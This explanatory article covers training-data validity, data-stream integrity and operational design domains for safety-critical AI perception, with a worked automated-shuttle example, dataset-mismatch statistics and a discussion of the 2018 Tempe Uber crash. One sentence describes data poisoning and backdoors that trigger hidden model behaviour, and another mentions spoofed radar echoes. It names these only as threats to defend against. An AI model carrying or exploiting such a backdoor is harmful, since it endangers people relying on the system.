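# Training-data validity and data-stream integrity in safety-critical AI systems

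## How faulty data makes an AI system unsafe

Training-data validity is how well the examples used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system suit the job people give it. Data-stream integrity means that data reaches the system without alteration, loss or corruption, during development and operation. Both matter most where an AI system drives a vehicle, advises a clinician or supports a pilot. Such a system can do harm even when its software runs exactly as written, because much of its behaviour comes from data.

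An application is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) points out that data cause harm only through the people or systems that use them. In its examples, none of which involved AI, wrong or misused data contributed to aircraft trying to take off from the wrong runway, ships running aground and patients receiving too much radiation.

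The more severe the harm a failure could cause, the rarer the failure must be. Civil aviation sets numerical limits on failure rates, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a single AI component. The component detects no-entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft so that the system can alert the crew. The pilots also watch for the signs, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour. Dividing that allowance among the system's parts leaves the detector with two failures in 10,000 taxi operations. The detector gets twelve images of each sign and needs six hits to confirm it, so it can miss the sign in up to about 12% of single images. Pai sets the requirement at 10%. This per-image rate meets the much stricter per-sign limit only if misses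 in successive images are independent of each other. Pai assumes they are, but water on the lens would violate that assumption.

### What a test score measures

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer works out from examples. For a pedestrian detector, the examples are photographs in which a person has drawn a box around each pedestrian. These boxes are called labels. The model starts as a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. For each photograph, the computer runs the formula, measures how far the result is from the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the formula produces boxes close to the labels and, if training has gone well, can also locate pedestrians in new photographs.

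An AI system learns to recognize pedestrians from examples, without code that describes one. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and other security agencies, explains that because models learn their decision logic from data, an attacker who can change the data can change the logic. An honest mistake in the data can also change it.

Engineers check whether training has worked by holding back some labelled examples and counting the model's errors on them. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies a specification for AI safety in road vehicles to a road-sign detector, using three separate sets of images. Development data are used to train the model. Internal test data, a fifth of the images of each kind of sign, are used to choose among candidate models. People outside the development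 team compile the verification data, which are used for the final check.

Even a scrupulous test gives a score only for its own mix of conditions. Statisticians call such a mix a distribution: the kinds of input that can occur, with how often each of them does. Pai puts the dependence in a formula. A trained model that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same image every time, right or wrong, so its failures are nothing like the random failures of a worn part. It has a failure probability only because the world supplies some images more often than others:

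probability of failure = Σ Pr(x) × e(x)

Here x is a possible input, Pr(x) is how often x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. A test estimates this sum, provided the test images occur in the same proportions as in operation.

A detector's errors can be large when its training data don't match the conditions it is used in. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving scenes and then tested them, unchanged, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a detector misses objects and when it raises false alarms. For pedestrians, scores were 21 to 27% lower in rain and 35 to 49% lower at night than on clear days. The best detector's score fell from 0.64 to 0.42 at night.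 Part of the drop might be due to a change of dataset, since the clear scenes and the bad-weather scenes come from different ones. But averaged over all kinds of object, scores fell by at most 3% in fog, so the change of dataset probably explains little of the loss at night. Some of the other figures are less reliable, such as the drop of up to 91% for trucks at night, which is based on only 22 trucks.

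Settings that engineers choose after training have the same limitation. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and engineers pick the threshold above which a detection counts. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tried a threshold that kept misses to 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% with the same threshold. Lowering the threshold brought misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, and it is hard to imagine any vehicle acting on that many. Taylor and colleagues also note that a miss leaves no trace at run time, so the system raises no error when it fails to detect a pedestrian.

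However, a detector can do worse by day than at night. Over more than 2,500 hours of driving data, the traffic-sign detector in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. It also did better in moderate rain and heavy snow than in clear weather. The night figure is a lower bound, because the people who check the recordings also struggle to see distant signs in the dark. Signs reflect headlights and pedestrians mostly don't, which may partly explain the contrast with the pedestrian results. The worst condition has to be measured for each detector and task.

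### Where faults get in

A hypothetical low-speed automated shuttle travels at 8 metres a second (about 29 km/h) and detects pedestrians with a radar and a 10-frame-per-second camera. Data enter the system by three paths: training data, files that configure or update the model, and live inputs.

A fault in the training data becomes part of the model. The most common concern is that the data are unrepresentative, with too few examples of a condition that matters. Hawkins found that a set of roughly 52,000 road images had too few showing heavy rain, and added synthetic images to make up the shortfall.

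Labels can be wrong as well. Researchers have long used KITTI, a collection of street scenes, to train and compare detectors for driving. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) identified at least 18% missing or inaccurate pedestrian labels in it. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators go through KITTI again and ended up with 60% more objects. That increase includes regions that the original labellers had deliberately marked "don't care", and many of the added objects are small or partly hidden. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed, the missing labels came to 2.4% of the original total.

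A missing label distorts both training and testing. In training, an unlabelled pedestrian counts as background, which pushes the model away from detecting people who look similar. In testing, a detector that finds the pedestrian is penalised for a false alarm, while one that misses the pedestrian is not penalised. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed detectors' scores but left their ranking largely the same. Flawed labels are therefore adequate for choosing between two detectors, but much less so for a safety engineer, who needs the actual miss rate.

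Someone may also have tampered with the training data. Such data poisoning can reduce a model's overall performance or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Configuration and update files are easy to overlook because people tend to think of them as part of the software. The invented shuttle would have files for its confidence threshold, camera calibration and route map, and would occasionally receive a new version of the model itself. Such a file can be malformed, which means it lacks the format, size, range or consistency that the receiving software relies on. Cloudflare (2025) traced a major failure of its web network to an oversized file that fed a machine-learning model. A well-formed file can also be out of date. If a mechanic replaces the shuttle's camera and the old calibration stays in place, every pedestrian may appear slightly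 to one side of their actual position.

Live inputs are the images and radar readings that arrive while the shuttle is moving. Hawkins defines acceptable input by the conditions in the world and the format of the data, such as the size and resolution of an image. An image that is cut off halfway fails on format. An image of a street in a snowstorm can be correctly formatted even though the snowstorm lies outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which engineers designed the system to operate safely. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a small trial in which rain on a vehicle's camera reduced the pedestrian detection rate from 100% to 8.3%, and blowing air across the lens raised it only to 41.6%. These percentages come from ten-second intervals in one experiment, which is too little evidence to generalise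 from, but they suggest how much useful information can be missing from an image that passes every format check.

Live data go stale quickly too. The shuttle covers 0.8 metres between one frame and the next, so an image that waits half a second in a queue shows a standing pedestrian 4 metres farther away than they really are. The same delay would hardly matter to a program that logs passenger numbers. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says that whether data are timely depends on their intended use. An attacker can also falsify live data, for example by sending the radar an echo of an obstacle that doesn't exist.

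The NSA guidance includes a fault that doesn't fit any of these descriptions very well, in which distances change from miles to kilometres upstream of the model. Each value arrives on time, correctly formatted and unaltered since it was sent, but the model will interpret it as miles.

### Validity and integrity

Data integrity means that data have not been altered, lost or corrupted, by accident or on purpose. Data validity means that the data are fit for a stated use, so they must be relevant, accurate, complete and representative of the operating conditions. Distances that arrive unaltered in kilometres have integrity, but they are not valid input for a model trained on miles.

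The road-sign detector in Hawkins was developed with images from Germany for a vehicle that would drive in Britain. Some of the images showed signs that British roads don't have, and the developers had to find and remove them. A checksum, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes, could have confirmed that the images were as the camera had recorded them, but not that they were suitable for Britain. Well-chosen data can also be corrupted later. Suppose the developers had chosen suitable British images, and a faulty copying script had then shifted every label to the next image. A review of how they chose the images wouldn't reveal the fault, but checking the copied data against a checksum taken before the copying would.

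Published definitions differ on how to separate validity from integrity. The Safety-Critical Systems Club defines integrity to mean that data are correct and true as well as unaltered, which includes much of validity. The road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800 lists integrity and representativeness as separate properties, according to the comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025). Keeping validity and integrity separate is useful because they need very different safeguards. Checksums, signatures and access controls protect integrity but can't establish validity, which requires comparing the data with the conditions of use.

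### Weighting errors by exposure

The hypothetical shuttle has 20,000 labelled images. The table compares the mix of conditions in these images with the conditions in which the shuttle runs. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the shuttle fails to detect. The last column assumes that the shuttle meets pedestrians equally often in all four conditions.

| Condition | Share of operation | Share of images | Images | Miss rate | Misses per 100,000 pedestrians met in operation |
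|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 85% | 17,000 | 0.1% | 70 |
| Wet day | 15% | 10% | 2,000 | 0.3% | 45 |
| Dry night | 12% | 4.5% | 900 | 0.5% | 60 |
| Wet night | 3% | 0.5% | 100 | 4% | 120 |

Nobody can list every possible image, but Pai's sum also works with images in groups. For each condition c, let p(c) be its share of operation and m(c) the miss rate within it. Then the overall risk of a miss is

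R = Σ p(c) × m(c)

Weighted by the operating shares, the overall miss rate is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.3% + 0.12 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 4%, or 0.295%. Weighted by the dataset's shares, it is 0.085% + 0.03% + 0.0225% + 0.02%, or about 0.16%. The two sums use the same model and miss rates and differ only in their weights. A developer who tested the shuttle on a fair sample of its own images would expect a little over half the misses that occur on the road. Wet nights make up 3% of operation but produce about 41% of the misses.

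If few people are out on wet nights, those nights contribute fewer misses, so exposure should be measured in pedestrians rather than hours. The sum also gives every miss equal weight, though a wet road lengthens the braking distance of any vehicle behind or ahead.

A developer who knows the operating shares can correct the forecast without new images by weighting the four miss rates by those shares. The weak point is then the 4%, which rests on at most 100 images. A better forecast does not make anyone safer, however. That requires lowering the miss rate itself, which may well take a far larger share of wet-night images in training than their 3% share of operation. Over-representing wet nights in training is compatible with weighting the forecast by operating shares. Hawkins similarly asks for equal numbers of every road sign in the development data, however rare the sign, but explicitly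 does not want the verification data balanced that way.

The same calculation helps decide where to spend effort. If the shuttle never missed another pedestrian on a dry day, its overall miss rate would fall only to 0.225%. If it stayed in the depot on wet nights, its miss rate over the remaining 97% of its operation would be 0.18%.

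## Stating the operating conditions and the data they require

The forecast for the invented shuttle divided the shuttle's work into dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights. Somebody had to choose those four conditions, and any condition they overlooked would have no images or miss rate and would be left out of the sum. Developers therefore need to write the conditions down before they collect data.

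### The design and the place

In its standard for automated road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions that engineers designed a system for, from the target operational domain (TOD), the real-world conditions that the system may meet where people use it. Because the TOD depends on the place, if several manufacturers bid to run shuttles in one town, each system has its own ODD but all have the same TOD.

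ISO is a little inconsistent about whether the TOD or the ODD should be wider. It treats the TOD as a requirement that every system's ODD must meet, but it also accepts that the TOD will often be wider, because no ODD can list everything that happens on a street. Suppose the shuttle's ODD excludes fog and the town has a dozen foggy mornings a year. The operator can keep the shuttle in the depot on those mornings, or the developer can collect fog images and try to widen the ODD. Neither helps much if fog forms during a trip. For that case, ISO asks for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre that the vehicle carries out when it leaves its ODD. The vehicle must also detect that it has left, which is a separate problem of run-time monitoring.

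ISO also calls for tests outside the ODD. Even if the shuttle were never meant to drive in fog, its developers would need some fog images to check that it stops.

### From intended use to a list of conditions

The list starts from the model's purpose. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the example of a detector that has to find stop signs early enough for a car to halt comfortably. They require it to detect a sign in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 metres, to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

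Similar reasoning gives the shuttle's minimum detection distance. If the shuttle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 8² / (2 × 2) = 16 metres to stop from full speed. It travels another 4 metres if it takes five camera frames to confirm a pedestrian. It therefore has to detect people at least 20 metres away, and even thousands of photographs of people at 5 metres would be weak evidence that it can.

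The next step is to list whatever could affect the model. ISO sorts conditions into scenery (such as lanes, junctions and roadworks), the environment (weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) adds the health of the system, meaning whether it has to keep working with worn parts or a failed sensor. For the shuttle, this would include operating with a scratched lens.

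Each condition then needs a range or a set of categories. Paterson and colleagues use four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. Some of their categories, such as "high" rain, depend on who is judging. A limit in millimetres per hour is easier to enforce, so the invented shuttle's ODD allows up to 10 mm of rain an hour and street lighting as dim as 5 lux. Kaakai and colleagues also record how often values occur, where that matters. The operating shares in the shuttle's forecast would come from such a record.

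Conditions also depend on each other. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). Some dependencies make a combination impossible, such as sun dazzling a camera at night. Others set conditional limits, such as allowing the shuttle to run after dark only on lit streets. Writing these dependencies down helps because combinations multiply quickly, and engineers don't have to photograph the ones they can rule out as impossible. The six features that Paterson and colleagues list give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Spread evenly, the shuttle's 20,000 images would provide fewer than 12 for each.

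Finally, the developers compare the list with the data. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes linking each scenario in the ODD to the images that show it. Developers can then easily spot scenarios with no images and remove images that match no scenario. Rabe has not yet evaluated the method on real driving datasets. The shuttle's developers need examples from outside the ODD, so they would be wise to move the unmatched images to a separate test set instead of deleting them.

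### Ordinary, extreme and misplaced data

Kaakai and colleagues classify the data that a model can receive in operation, using an aircraft's takeoff as their example. The component that contains the model has to work at speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on takeoffs from below sea level to train the model, so the designers restrict it to altitudes at or above sea level. The component has to handle takeoffs from lower airports in some other way.

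A data point's category therefore depends on which domain it is judged against. A takeoff at sea level and Mach 0.1 is at the limit of the model's domain but well inside the component's. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so if the requirements do not account for them, the actual operating domain is wider than the specified one.

The table applies the categories to the invented shuttle.

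| Category | Shuttle example | What it demands of the model | What it demands of the surrounding system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal: inside the domain, away from its limits | 2 mm of rain an hour, by day | Meet its requirements on images it never saw in training | Watch for changes in the data and for regions where the model does badly |
| Edge case: one condition at its limit | 10 mm of rain an hour, by day | Still give correct output, perhaps with extra training examples | Monitor extreme values and switch to another function if necessary |
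| Corner case: two or more conditions at their limits | 10 mm of rain an hour, at 5 lux | Still give correct output, perhaps with extra training examples | Monitor extreme values and switch to another function if necessary |
| Outlier: outside the domain | Snow | None, because it should never receive such data | Detect the data, then block them or switch to another function |
| Inlier: data that an error has moved into the domain | An inch of rain an hour (25 mm) that software reads as 1 mm | None, but developers must keep such data out of training | Cross-check against a different source |
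| Novelty: inside the domain only because a condition is missing from the list | Low sun in the lens, if nobody listed glare | None, but developers must find the missing condition | Check that outputs are plausible, which catches only some cases |

"Edge case" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday talk about self-driving cars, where it can mean anything rare or strange. The formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" extreme value, which would include every edge case, but all the paper's corner-case examples have two. Some combinations of extreme values are impossible. For example, an aircraft can't be standing still before takeoff at 15,000 feet, because no runway exists at that altitude. Kaakai and colleagues count such points as outliers.

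Inliers and novelties are the hardest to catch. In the paper's example of an inlier, a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, and the model produces a control value that suits the higher altitude while the aircraft is near the ground. The change from miles to kilometres in the NSA guidance could cause the same kind of fault.

In the example of a novelty, the domain lists altitude and speed but not air temperature. In warmer air, the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, so the model receives a value that looks normal but is wrong for the circumstances. A run-time monitor may well miss this because, as Kaakai and colleagues point out, a feature the system could detect would already have been among the listed conditions. The main defence is therefore a thorough list of conditions, drawn up before training and corrected with experience.

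### Requirements for the dataset

Developers need more than a list of operating conditions to decide which images to collect. Under AMLAS, the safety-case method that Paterson and colleagues set out, they write requirements for four properties of the data. Relevance is how well the data match the operating environment and the system's equipment. Completeness is whether the data cover every class of object under the conditions that matter. Accuracy concerns errors and variations in collecting, processing and labelling. Balance is whether each class has enough examples.

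For the invented shuttle, one requirement of each kind might be:

- For relevance, every image comes from the shuttle's model of camera at its mounting height, or from a camera with the same resolution and field of view.
- For completeness, at least 50 images show a pedestrian in each combination of day or night, dry or wet road, distance (under 10 metres, 10 to 20, or 20 to 30) and position (at a crossing or away from one).
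- For accuracy, every pedestrian within 30 metres has a box that encloses the whole body, including any part behind a parked car, and a second annotator checks a random tenth of the images.
- For balance, the dataset contains at least 1,000 examples each of adults, children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles.

The current dataset fails the completeness requirement. Six of the 24 combinations are on wet nights, and at 50 images per combination they need 300 images if each image counts only once. The shuttle's dataset has 100 wet-night images, so the developers need at least 200 more. The minimum of 50 is arbitrary and far too small to measure a low miss rate, but it is enough to expose a gap.

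A dataset can be representative without being balanced. One that exactly matched the mix of people on the street might contain very few wheelchair users, and a model trained on it could miss them with little effect on its average score.

Other requirements are harder to check. For example, Paterson and colleagues require images to be "sufficiently representative" of those from the vehicle's camera, but they don't specify how similar the images must be. Statistical measures of the distance between datasets can help to settle that. For the verification data, they drop the requirements for balance and completeness and instead ask for extra difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Results on such a set need to be weighted by each condition's share of operation before they can be used as a forecast.

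### Conditions that people can name

All of this relies on words such as "rain" and "night". Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a neural network's real domain is quite different, because the network receives arrays of numbers, and the arrays it handles well need not follow any boundary that a person would draw. In their example, an object detector identified a building with street art on it as a bus. An ODD that listed weather, light and road layout would not reveal the risk of that error.

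They worry that developers will refine the human-written ODD, pass the tests based on it and become falsely confident. They would rather probe the trained model to find out where it works, compare the result with the written ODD and then deal with the gaps. They would retrain only if a gap is dangerous and nothing else in the system can compensate for it. They are unsure how feasible this is.

Some results support them. For example, a traffic-sign detector did better at night than by day, and fog had only a small effect on the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested. Evidently, we can't reliably predict which conditions will be hard for a model from which ones are hard for people.

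But people also have to be able to review and enforce an ODD. A dispatcher can look at a rain gauge and keep the shuttle in the depot, and a regulator can ask for test results at 10 mm an hour. Neither could make much use of a boundary defined on raw pixel values, since a single high-definition frame has more than six million of them. Ryan and McDermid acknowledge the related difficulty that safety engineers could use the network's domain only after someone had translated it into real-world terms. It seems best to keep named conditions as operating limits and measure separately where the model fails. If failures cluster in a way that no listed condition explains, the list probably needs another entry.

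### Deriving the conditions from data

Christensen and colleagues propose letting recorded data draw the boundary. Each record is a point whose coordinates are conditions such as altitude and speed. Their method gives every point a bell-shaped zone of influence, with a value of 1 at the point itself that falls towards 0 with distance. For a new set of conditions x, it combines the influence αᵢ(x) of every recorded point i:

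α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded points have influences of 0.6 and 0.5 at x, and the rest are too far away to matter, then α(x) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The conditions count as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Developers choose the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, and the method uses records it held back to set the threshold. If they also have examples of conditions that should be outside, the method shrinks the nearby zones until those examples are excluded.

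This follows the data more closely than one convex outline around all the points, which would fill in any holes. When the researchers cut a region out of a set of aircraft collision-avoidance data, the outline wrongly included 55% of test points from that region. The new method included 4%, and about 0.5% once it had examples of what to exclude.

The main test used two collision-avoidance systems with known domains, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted belonged to the known domain. However, with the permitted exclusions set at 10%, the method recovered only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% applies to conditions that resemble the recordings, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the known domains.

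Christensen and colleagues accept that unsafe conditions stay in the derived ODD if the records contain them. This is a less cautious mistake than leaving out valid conditions. The method finds the conditions in which operation has taken place, so its result is closer to a partial record of the TOD than to a statement of what the system can handle safely.

The method also can't reveal a condition that nobody recorded. If the records contain altitude and speed but not air temperature, the boundary won't show that temperature matters. The method therefore only partly answers Ryan and McDermid, because the data determine the shape of the boundary but people choose what to measure. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support expert judgement rather than replace it.

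### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the limits Uber had set for testing in the area. Vehicles could drive on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. On the night of the crash, the vehicle was within all of these limits, driving a mapped route at no more than 45 mph on a dry, lit road. None of the limits concerned how pedestrians behave.

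The condition was missing from the software's design, which the NTSB found "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system predicted an object's path by assigning it a likely goal, such as continuing along its lane. It assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict their crossing only by consistently tracking them as pedestrians.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It detected a collision risk 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. The vehicle was travelling at 39 mph when the operator began to steer, 0.02 seconds before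 it hit her.

Uber knew that people crossed roads in this way. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and operator training included practice with motorised dummies. Although crossing there was illegal, a list of operating conditions has to include what people actually do.

The missing condition was only part of the cause. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator failed to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment was among the contributing factors. The NTSB also describes a fault in the design, but makes no finding that the training images lacked such pedestrians.

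Ryan and McDermid cite the crash as a deadly result of a network not understanding its domain. That explanation fits the changing classifications but not the missing goal, because an engineer could have written "pedestrians cross away from crosswalks" in the ODD, and a reviewer could have noticed that it wasn't there.

Recordings from those 50,000 trips probably contained many such crossings. But the method Christensen and colleagues propose would have identified them only if someone had chosen to record distance from a crosswalk as a condition. Even then, without examples marked as unsafe, it would have placed those crossings inside the ODD, although the software was not designed to handle them.

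## Measuring whether a dataset represents the operating conditions

Developers can use a list of operating conditions to decide what to count in their data. The counts show whether the data is complete, meaning that every relevant condition and combination appears, and how representative it is, meaning how closely the proportions match those in operation. The hypothetical shuttle's dataset has images of all four of its conditions but underrepresents wet nights, which make up 3% of the shuttle's operation and only 0.5% of its images.

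### Choosing the proportions to match

To judge representativeness, developers need a target distribution, meaning the proportions in which they expect the conditions to occur. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center (DLR), 2026) ranks the sources for this distribution in order of preference. Records of real operation come first, followed by data from a representative simulation, an assumption based on physics, and finally expert judgement or existing standards. If developers have none of these, they mark the condition as undefined. They record their reasons for whichever source they choose.

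For the invented shuttle, weather records and the timetable could supply the shares of wet days and dry nights. Physics could be used to work out how common each distance to a pedestrian should be. As the shuttle approaches someone at constant speed, its camera takes one picture every 0.8 metres, so all distances should be about equally common. The share of pedestrians pushing bicycles might have to come from someone who knows the town. Even operating records can be biased. For example, if an earlier shuttle stayed in the depot whenever it rained hard, its log would understate how often it rains.

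The target also has to allow for conditions that tend to occur together. The shuttle drives on wet roads 18% of the time, in the dark 15% of the time, and on wet roads in the dark 3% of the time. If the two conditions were independent, they would coincide 2.7% of the time. The gap is small here, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that ignoring such dependencies can bias the whole comparison. Calculating every joint probability by hand quickly becomes unmanageable. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes that engineers specify only how common each condition is and how the conditions influence each other, and let an algorithm compute the joint probabilities.

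### Four measures of mismatch

Let p(c) be the target share of condition c, q(c) its share of the dataset, and n the number of images.

The chi-squared test assesses whether chance alone could explain the mismatch if someone had drawn the images at random from the target distribution. Its statistic is

χ² = n × Σ (q(c) − p(c))² / p(c)

With four conditions, a χ² above about 7.8 leads to rejection at the usual 5% level, and the shuttle's χ² is about 2,330. However, doubling the number of images doubles χ² even if the proportions stay the same, so in a large enough dataset even trivial differences lead to rejection.

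Cramér's V removes the effect of dataset size:

V = √(χ² / n)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the dataset's proportions stand in for the target's:

KL = Σ p(c) × ln(p(c) / q(c))

The measure grows quickly when the dataset has very little of something the target contains, and becomes infinite if the dataset has none. To keep it finite, Stefani and colleagues give empty categories a share of one in a million.

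Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

The total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of conditions. The table shows the calculation of each term for the shuttle.

| Condition | Target share p | Dataset share q | (q − p)² / p | p × ln(p / q) | Absolute difference |
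|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.0321 | −0.1359 | 0.150 |
| Wet day | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0167 | 0.0608 | 0.050 |
| Dry night | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.0469 | 0.1177 | 0.075 |
| Wet night | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0208 | 0.0538 | 0.025 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.1165 | 0.0964 | 0.300 |

The KL divergence is therefore about 0.096, V is √0.1165 or about 0.34, and the total variation distance is 0.15.

Stefani and colleagues suggest how to interpret the first two. They call a KL divergence between 0.05 and 0.15 "good" and a V between 0.30 and 0.40 "poor", so the shuttle's dataset is good by KL divergence but poor by V. They chose these thresholds themselves because European aviation guidance sets none. They adapted the scale for V from a textbook on statistics for the behavioural sciences, where it was not based on how dangerous a gap in the data might be.

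### What a single number can hide

Wet nights have only a sixth of the share they should have in the shuttle's dataset, and they account for 120 of the 295 missed pedestrians forecast per 100,000. Yet they contribute only a twelfth of the total variation distance, and they contribute less than dry nights to all three measures. The measures compare proportions and don't account for the 4% miss rate.

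Suppose the developers corrected every proportion except this one, but ended up with only ten wet-night images out of 20,000 and the surplus in dry days. The KL divergence would be 0.094, V would be 0.17 and the total variation distance would be 0.03. All three are better than before, and the KL divergence and V now both count as "good", although the dataset has a tenth as many images of the most dangerous condition. Developers can catch this by also listing p(c)/q(c) for each condition. On wet nights this ratio is 6 for the original dataset and 60 for the revised one.

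Stefani and colleagues met some of these difficulties when they applied the measures to 1.97 million rows of data from simulated near-collisions between aircraft. The chi-squared test, which European guidance names as a suitable method, rejected even the time until the aircraft were closest, a variable whose distribution matched its target almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of 0.0002.

Relative altitude was very different. Stefani and colleagues divided its range into intervals, or bins, and found data in 89.65% of them, but the KL divergence was 1.04, about twice their threshold for failure. Most of the data came from aircraft within 500 feet of each other in altitude, whereas the target was a bell curve spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. A large divergence can result from a problem with the data or with the target, and here the target may be partly at fault. They chose it by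 judgement, and they acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes.

The published values of V don't seem to fit the published formula. For the time to closest approach, V is 0.0013 and there are at most 1.97 million rows, so χ² is at most about 3. With 100 bins, the test rejects a fit only when χ² exceeds about 123, so it should have accepted this one easily. An extra division by √(number of bins − 1) would explain most of the discrepancy. This is an inference from the printed figures, but it matters to anyone who uses the scale, because the same division would lower the shuttle's V from 0.34 to just under 0.20, which counts as "good".

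Stefani and colleagues first require data in every bin and then a satisfactory result on both measures, but the dataset with ten wet-night images would still pass.

### When the operating proportions are uncertain

The shuttle example so far assumes that the operating shares are known. In practice, developers have to estimate the shares in the TOD, the conditions the system will meet. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues at the University of Warwick therefore report representativeness as an interval.

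Their method is Bayesian, which means that it combines a prior belief with observations. The analyst starts with an expected share y(c) for each condition and a strength n₀, which says how many observations that belief is worth. After n observations, of which k(c) fall in condition c, the estimated share is

(n₀ × y(c) + k(c)) / (n₀ + n)

Nobody can justify one exact value of n₀, so the analyst calculates the distance between the dataset and the estimated TOD for a range of values and reports the smallest and largest results.

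In the Warwick example, five factors with two values each, such as clear or adverse weather and light or heavy traffic, give 32 categories. The researchers generated 1,600 driving scenarios and gave extra weight to difficult conditions, for example by multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4. For prior strengths from 5 to 20, they found a total variation distance of only 0.001 to 0.005 and concluded that the scenarios were highly representative.

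That is surprising for a set that its designers had skewed on purpose. One explanation is that they used the scenarios' own counts as the observations of the TOD. The estimate would then be a blend of the prior and the scenarios themselves, and the distance would have to be

TV = D₀ × n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600)

where D₀ is the distance between the scenarios and the prior. At strengths of 5, 10 and 20, the fraction is 0.0031, 0.0062 and 0.0123. The published distances of 0.00114, 0.00227 and 0.00452 are each about 0.37 times the fraction, as they would be if this explanation were right. With separate operating data, the distance would not normally shrink towards zero as the prior weakened. The paper also uses the same symbol for both sets of counts. On this reading, a small distance was inevitable, because the comparison was largely between the scenarios and themselves.

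This is my inference from the numbers Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report, not a claim they make, and not all of the numbers fit. Their probability tables imply a D₀ of about 0.11 rather than 0.37, and at a strength of 15 they report 0.0031 where the formula gives 0.0034. But even 0.11 is more than 20 times the largest distance they report, and roughly what a large, separate sample of operations would have shown if the prior was correct.

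The method could still be useful with separate data, though its interval covers only uncertainty about the strength of the prior. Suppose the shuttle's developers expected 3% of trips to be on wet nights and then logged six such trips out of 100. Raising the prior strength from 5 to 20 would lower the estimated share from 5.9% to 5.5%. The logged trips alone are compatible with a true share between about 2% and 13%, so the interval would be far too narrow.

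### Matching proportions or oversampling hazards

A test score depends on the mix of examples in the test set. In Wiesbrock's illustration, a classifier that recognises cats better than dogs scores 94% when nine in ten test animals are cats and 86% when nine in ten are dogs. The score needs no correction for the mix if the test set has the same proportions as the data the classifier will meet in operation.

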